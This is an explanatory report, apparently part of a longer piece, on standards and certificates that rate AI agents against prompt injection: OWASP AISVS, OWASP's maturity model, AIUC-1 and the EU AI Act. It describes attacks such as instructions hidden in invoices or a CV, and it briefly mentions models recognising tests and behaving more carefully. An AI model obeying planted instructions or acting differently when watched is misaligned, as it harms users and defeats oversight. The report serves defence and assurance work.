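OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) reached version 1.0 in 2026. Its 12 chapters cover an AI system's life from training data to monitoring after release. The chapters most relevant to prompt injection are those on input validation, agents, and the Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to outside tools. Each of the standard's 191 requirements belongs to one of three levels, which OWASP describes as follows.

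| Level | Controls | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline | Every AI application, including internal tools and low-risk systems |
| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets, regulated industries |

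A company chooses its target level according to the system's risk, and OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. The invoice assistant should meet at least Level 2 because it handles bank details and can send confidential files. A hospital that used the same assistant might choose Level 3. An agent at Level 1 hasn't necessarily done badly in any test, because the company sets the target in advance and may have wanted only the baseline.

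The standard became much shorter before its release. In the programme for a talk on 25 June 2026, OWASP (2026) still described it as having more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. Published comments on the drafts may therefore refer to requirements that OWASP later reworded, renumbered or dropped.

### What an assessor would inspect

According to OWASP's *序文*, the preface to a partly translated Japanese edition of a draft, every requirement begins with "Verify that", and an assessor can confirm it by testing, inspection or audit. OWASP also maintains a wiki that suggests audit steps and evidence for each requirement.

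*The first real standard for AI security* (2026), a commentary on the April 2026 draft, summarises several input validation requirements. The table applies three of them to the invoice assistant.

| Draft requirement | What an assessor might inspect | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1: Treat all outside input as untrusted and screen it for prompt injection | Settings that send every invoice through a detector, and the detector's log entry for a test invoice | How many injections the detector misses |
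| 2.1.2: Make the developer's instructions override the user's, including over several steps | How the harness marks each part of the input, and conversations in which a user contradicts the developer | Whether the model would keep to this order if an attacker tried another wording |
| 2.7.2: Treat text extracted from images and audio as untrusted | Whether text from a scanned invoice goes through the same detector as typed text | How well the detector copes with errors in the extracted text |

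Some requirements are much easier to verify than others. Draft requirement 2.2.1 requires the software to convert look-alike and invisible characters to a standard form before the model receives the text. An assessor can send in such characters, check the output and be fairly sure whether the software complies. Requirement 2.1.2 is harder to verify because a model's preference for the developer's instructions is a learned tendency. An assessor can confirm that the vendor tried to enforce this preference and that it held in the conversations tested, but not that it will always hold.

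Version 1.0 also covers what outside tools send back to an agent. Beard reports in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article for the assurance company LRQA, that software must screen these responses for indirect prompt injection before they reach the model. This matters for the invoice assistant because it opens invoices through a tool.

### Why a level does not measure resistance

Suppose two suppliers each put a detector in front of their invoice assistant. One detector catches 60% of injections and the other catches 99%. Both suppliers meet requirement 2.1.1 as the commentary describes it, but out of 200 malicious invoices the first detector would let through 80 and the second would let through two. The level is evidence that each assistant has a detector, but it can't be used to compare how well the detectors work.

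*The first real standard for AI security* objects that the draft sets neither a required detection rate nor an acceptable rate of false alarms. It calls for a method of deciding what is good enough for each control, rather than fixed thresholds imposed by OWASP. That seems the better approach, because a required detection rate of 95% would mean little unless OWASP also specified the test attacks, and suppliers could then build detectors for those attacks alone.

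The objection is weaker for controls outside the model. If software blocks every payment until a clerk approves it, the block works regardless of what the model has read, so an assessor who confirms that it covers every payment route has checked most of what matters. A level is therefore better evidence of what an agent is permitted to do than of how well it recognises an injection, though the level combines both in a single number.

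The commentary also criticises the draft for leaving "evaluation awareness" to Level 3. This is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, after which it may behave more carefully than usual. Irarrázaval's email assistant, for example, noted that its incoming mail looked like a security exercise. The commentary recommends addressing the problem at Level 1, arguing that every test result is otherwise suspect. The concern is reasonable for any requirement that relies on the model's own behaviour, but it doesn't apply to controls such as a fixed limit on payments, which works the same way whether or not the model is being tested.

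Most agent vendors rent their model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. They can't inspect its training data or retrain it, so they can't meet some requirements themselves. The commentary advises them to ask the developer for evidence and to treat a refusal as a business risk. A vendor that claims a level should be able to show which controls it checked and which it accepted without checking.

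### OWASP's maturity model for organisations

In June 2026 OWASP published a different kind of scale, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, which grades how well an organisation governs its agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, the researcher whose diagnosis of prompt injection appeared in the first section, presented the scale at a conference in London. He said companies are deploying agents faster than they can govern them.

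| Governance level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 0 | It does not recognise that agents bring risks of their own, and keeps few logs |
| 1 | It runs pilot projects without defined limits on the agents' autonomy, and red-teams them occasionally |
| 2 | It has formal policies and a named owner, involves people in high-impact decisions and monitors agents periodically |
| 3 | It monitors agents continuously, can pause them and has software enforce its policies |

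A second scale, from AT0 to AT5, classifies the agent. AT0 covers tools that staff use without approval, AT1 a vendor's built-in assistant, AT2 a vendor's platform that works with the company's data, and AT3 an agent that a non-programmer assembles. An AT4 agent writes and runs code, and an AT5 agent is one the company built itself.

The company rates each workflow on both scales and looks up the result in a coloured grid. Green means the governance suits the agent, yellow means the security team may not see everything the agent does, and red means the agent is running without the right level of governance. If a workflow is red, the company can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough.

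The AT numbers don't rank agents by danger. The invoice assistant might be AT2 if the accounts department bought it and AT5 if the company built it, although a malicious invoice could do the same damage either way. An unapproved tool has the lowest number but may be the most worrying, because the company doesn't know it exists.

The governance level also does not describe how well any agent resists attack. A Level 3 organisation could run an agent that follows most planted instructions, though it should notice this sooner than a lower-level one and be able to stop the agent. A customer who receives a report of "Level 3" needs to know that it describes the company, whereas Level 3 on the verification standard refers to the controls in a system.

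### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Its insurance business gives it an interest in how often agents cause losses and in persuading companies to have their agents certified. The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

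Requirement B001, on adversarial robustness, deals most directly with prompt injection. The text of the standard attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists what a company should do:

- Draw up a classification of attacks that fits the system and its uses.
- Have the system tested at least every quarter, for example with prompt injections, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls.
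- Keep secure records of the test cases, methods and results.
- Give each finding an owner and a deadline that depends on its severity.

B001 sets no maximum attack success rate. If one in ten malicious invoices succeeded, the vendor would have to record the problem and schedule a repair, but B001 doesn't specify whether the vendor could still receive the certificate. B001 goes further than a requirement to install a detector, because it requires somebody to attack the system regularly and the vendor to respond to the results.

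Another requirement, D004, is that outside experts test the agent's tool calls every quarter, including for unauthorised actions and access to restricted information. D003 requires the vendor to restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each call, and cap the number and value of transactions. Under D003, human approval for sensitive actions is optional. An invoice assistant could therefore hold an AIUC-1 certificate without a clerk approving its payments, whereas the April draft of OWASP's standard required approval for any payment.

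### Who tests, who audits and what the certificate covers

AIUC runs the technical tests itself. Auditors accredited by AIUC examine the vendor's policies, records and other evidence, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts a year, with technical tests every quarter. The auditors include Schellman, the first to be accredited, and BSI. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of "operational controls", meaning a company's governance, policies and processes.

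Sigman (2026), a manager at the auditor Schellman, describes the sequence in *What is AIUC-1?*. AIUC first helps the vendor find and close gaps in its controls. Next it tests the system against realistic attacks, and the audit comes last. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

A certificate applies to a particular agentic system, and the requirements depend on what that system can do. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, describes this as one of the standard's strengths, since an agent that only writes text needs different controls from one that runs code. Some requirements, such as flagging risky outputs for human review, are also optional. Two certified agents may therefore have met different requirements, and a buyer can't tell from the certificate's name which ones each agent met.

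There is little public evidence about certified agents. *AIUC-1*, an unsigned online guide to the scheme, lists three certified companies: the automation company UiPath, certified in March 2026; Intercom, for its customer service agent Fin; and the voice company ElevenLabs, which also contributed to the standard. UiPath's certification covered "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios".

Testing with 2,000 scenarios is fairly extensive, but the number doesn't measure how well UiPath's agents performed. AIUC also tests for invented facts, data leaks and harmful outputs, so only some of the scenarios would have involved prompt injection. If all 2,000 had been independent injection attempts and none had succeeded, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.15%. A buyer can't draw that kind of conclusion without knowing the number of injection scenarios, how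 many succeeded and which tools the agents had.

### Doubts about the certificate

The fullest published critique is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser. He regards the certificate as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, but has three concerns about how the scheme works.

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides the scope of the certification, including which product it covers and with which tools and data. A supplier could certify an invoice assistant that only reads documents and then sell a version that also sends email. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC has since proposed definitions of an agent and of the larger system around it, though these were for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. AIUC agrees that an assessment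 has to specify the whole system, including its permissions and the points where a person must approve an action.

Zeltser is also concerned that the vendor chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors want repeat business, and a vendor may prefer one that promises a quick and easy audit. He has seen such promises damage the credibility of SOC 2, an older and widely used report on a service company's security controls. He also warns that documents alone may satisfy an auditor in the safety and society domains, where requirements depend more on judgment.

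Zeltser thinks the most serious problem is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. In the process Sigman describes, AIUC also helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

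AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents failed. The rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. But this reason applies only to agents that AIUC also insures. If a vendor buys the certificate without a policy, a successful attack does some harm to AIUC's reputation, but AIUC pays no claim. The incentive also depends on how AIUC's possible losses compare with its certification income.

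AIUC discloses its commercial interest in its July submission. It asks for transparency about assessors' independence and conflicts of interest, and says that certificates should inform a buyer's judgment but never replace it. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers could spread false confidence through a whole industry. These positions are sensible, but they don't change the company's several roles.

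AIUC-1 is also young, and it depends on AIUC's own authority. By contrast, ISO 42001 certificates for AI management come from bodies accredited by an outside organisation, and the American Institute of CPAs governs SOC 2. Zeltser expects AIUC-1 to gain or lose credibility over several cycles of audits. Until then, nobody can compare the record of certified agents with that of similar uncertified ones, which would be the most direct evidence that the certificate is meaningful.

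### How ratings become outdated

A rating can become outdated even if the agent doesn't change, because attacks improve. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a perfect result in computer-use tests, but no longer did when tested against Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker.

The agent usually changes too. The vendor may switch to a newer model, or the accounts department may give the assistant access to another folder. The AIUC submission lists changes that should prompt a new assessment of the affected parts, including a new model version, different instructions or guardrails, new tools or permissions, a larger role for memory, and new threats. If the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected, it can repeat only the relevant tests, which takes less work than starting again.

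AIUC-1 handles change mainly on a schedule, with quarterly tests, an annual audit and AIUC's quarterly revisions of the standard. Resilient Cyber argues that a single assessment reveals almost nothing about how an agent will behave six months later, and considers the quarterly tests a major improvement on annual audits. Even so, a vendor that changed models the day after a test could run the new model for almost three months before the next test.

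Two other requirements partly fill that gap. The vendor must decide which changes need formal approval, and must test those changes internally before release. The standard suggests requiring approval for a new model, major changes to the instructions, and the addition or removal of guardrails. It doesn't suggest this for new tools and permissions, although AIUC's list for the Financial Stability Board includes them and a careful vendor would too.

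Similarly, a draft requirement from HITRUST, which runs another security certification scheme, would require companies to reassess an AI system at least once a year, and before they deploy a new model or significantly change the supporting infrastructure. Permission to email strangers might not count as a change of infrastructure, so the accounts department could give it to the system without triggering a new assessment.

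OWASP's verification standard has a chapter on managing changes to models, and OWASP locks each released version of the standard so that its requirements stay fixed. If a supplier claims Level 2 under version 1.0, the buyer knows which requirements applied, but still has to ask when the assessor checked the agent and which model it was using at the time. With the maturity model, a company would have to place a workflow on the grid again whenever its agent changed type, for example by gaining the ability to run code.

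### Self-assessment, paid audits and government testing

OWASP suggests using its standard as a design checklist, in audits and when choosing suppliers, but its introduction to the standard names no body that certifies the results. A company can assess itself, and this works well while it is still designing a system. The security consultancy Blueinfy circulates questionnaires drawn from the standard before or during development. One of the questions is whether an agent can use privileged tools without sufficient authorisation. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that teams find gaps this way while they are still cheap to fix.

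A company trying to improve its own system has little reason to answer such questions dishonestly, but a supplier trying to win a contract has an incentive to. Resilient Cyber points to the US defence industry, where relying on self-assessment to protect sensitive information was a mistake that led to a certification programme. A self-assessed level is more convincing if the supplier hands over the evidence for each requirement, so the buyer can check a few.

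The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between outside reviewers who check whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions and those who test the system again with independent methods. An auditor who reads the records of an injection test does the first. AIUC's quarterly tests are closer to the second and provide better evidence about resistance to attack, even though the vendor pays for both. Beard likewise recommends using OWASP's standard to strengthen penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, though LRQA has an interest in promoting such tests.

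Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also have skilled attackers, as their hijacking tests showed. But a government can have its own interests. CAISI, for example, is an American agency that has compared American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Others can check such results if the agency publishes its method, as CAISI did for its hijacking tests.

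The larger limitation is that these institutes have mostly tested models in simulated settings. None of their tests described here produced a grade for a commercial agent, let alone for one company's deployment of it. A government test might help the invoice assistant's vendor choose a model, and a paid audit could examine the finished product. Only the accounts department, or someone it pays, can check the permissions the department has set.

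AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a bank has properly configured and controlled a particular use of the product. The same is true of AIUC's own certificates.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. According to Scrut's *AI Compliance*, these systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Hiding an instruction in a document fits that description. A high-risk system's technical documentation must also cover the measures taken to make it robust.

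The duty applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These generally include software that scores job applicants, but probably not an assistant that processes invoices. The duty would therefore probably apply to the recruiter's system in the first section, whose model read a CV with a hidden instruction.

The EU has also postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

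Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resilience but doesn't require a company to obtain a prompt injection rating. It refers to benchmarks and measurement methods that others have to develop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, aims to inform that work. A high level under OWASP's standard or an AIUC-1 certificate might help a company document its measures, but neither proves compliance.

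No law elsewhere appears to require such a rating either. For now, pressure comes mostly from customers, and Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1 is that buyers ask for it. Buyers can also cite individual requirements when evaluating suppliers, as OWASP suggests. The accounts department, for example, could make its contract conditional on human approval of payments and a new injection test whenever the vendor changes the model.
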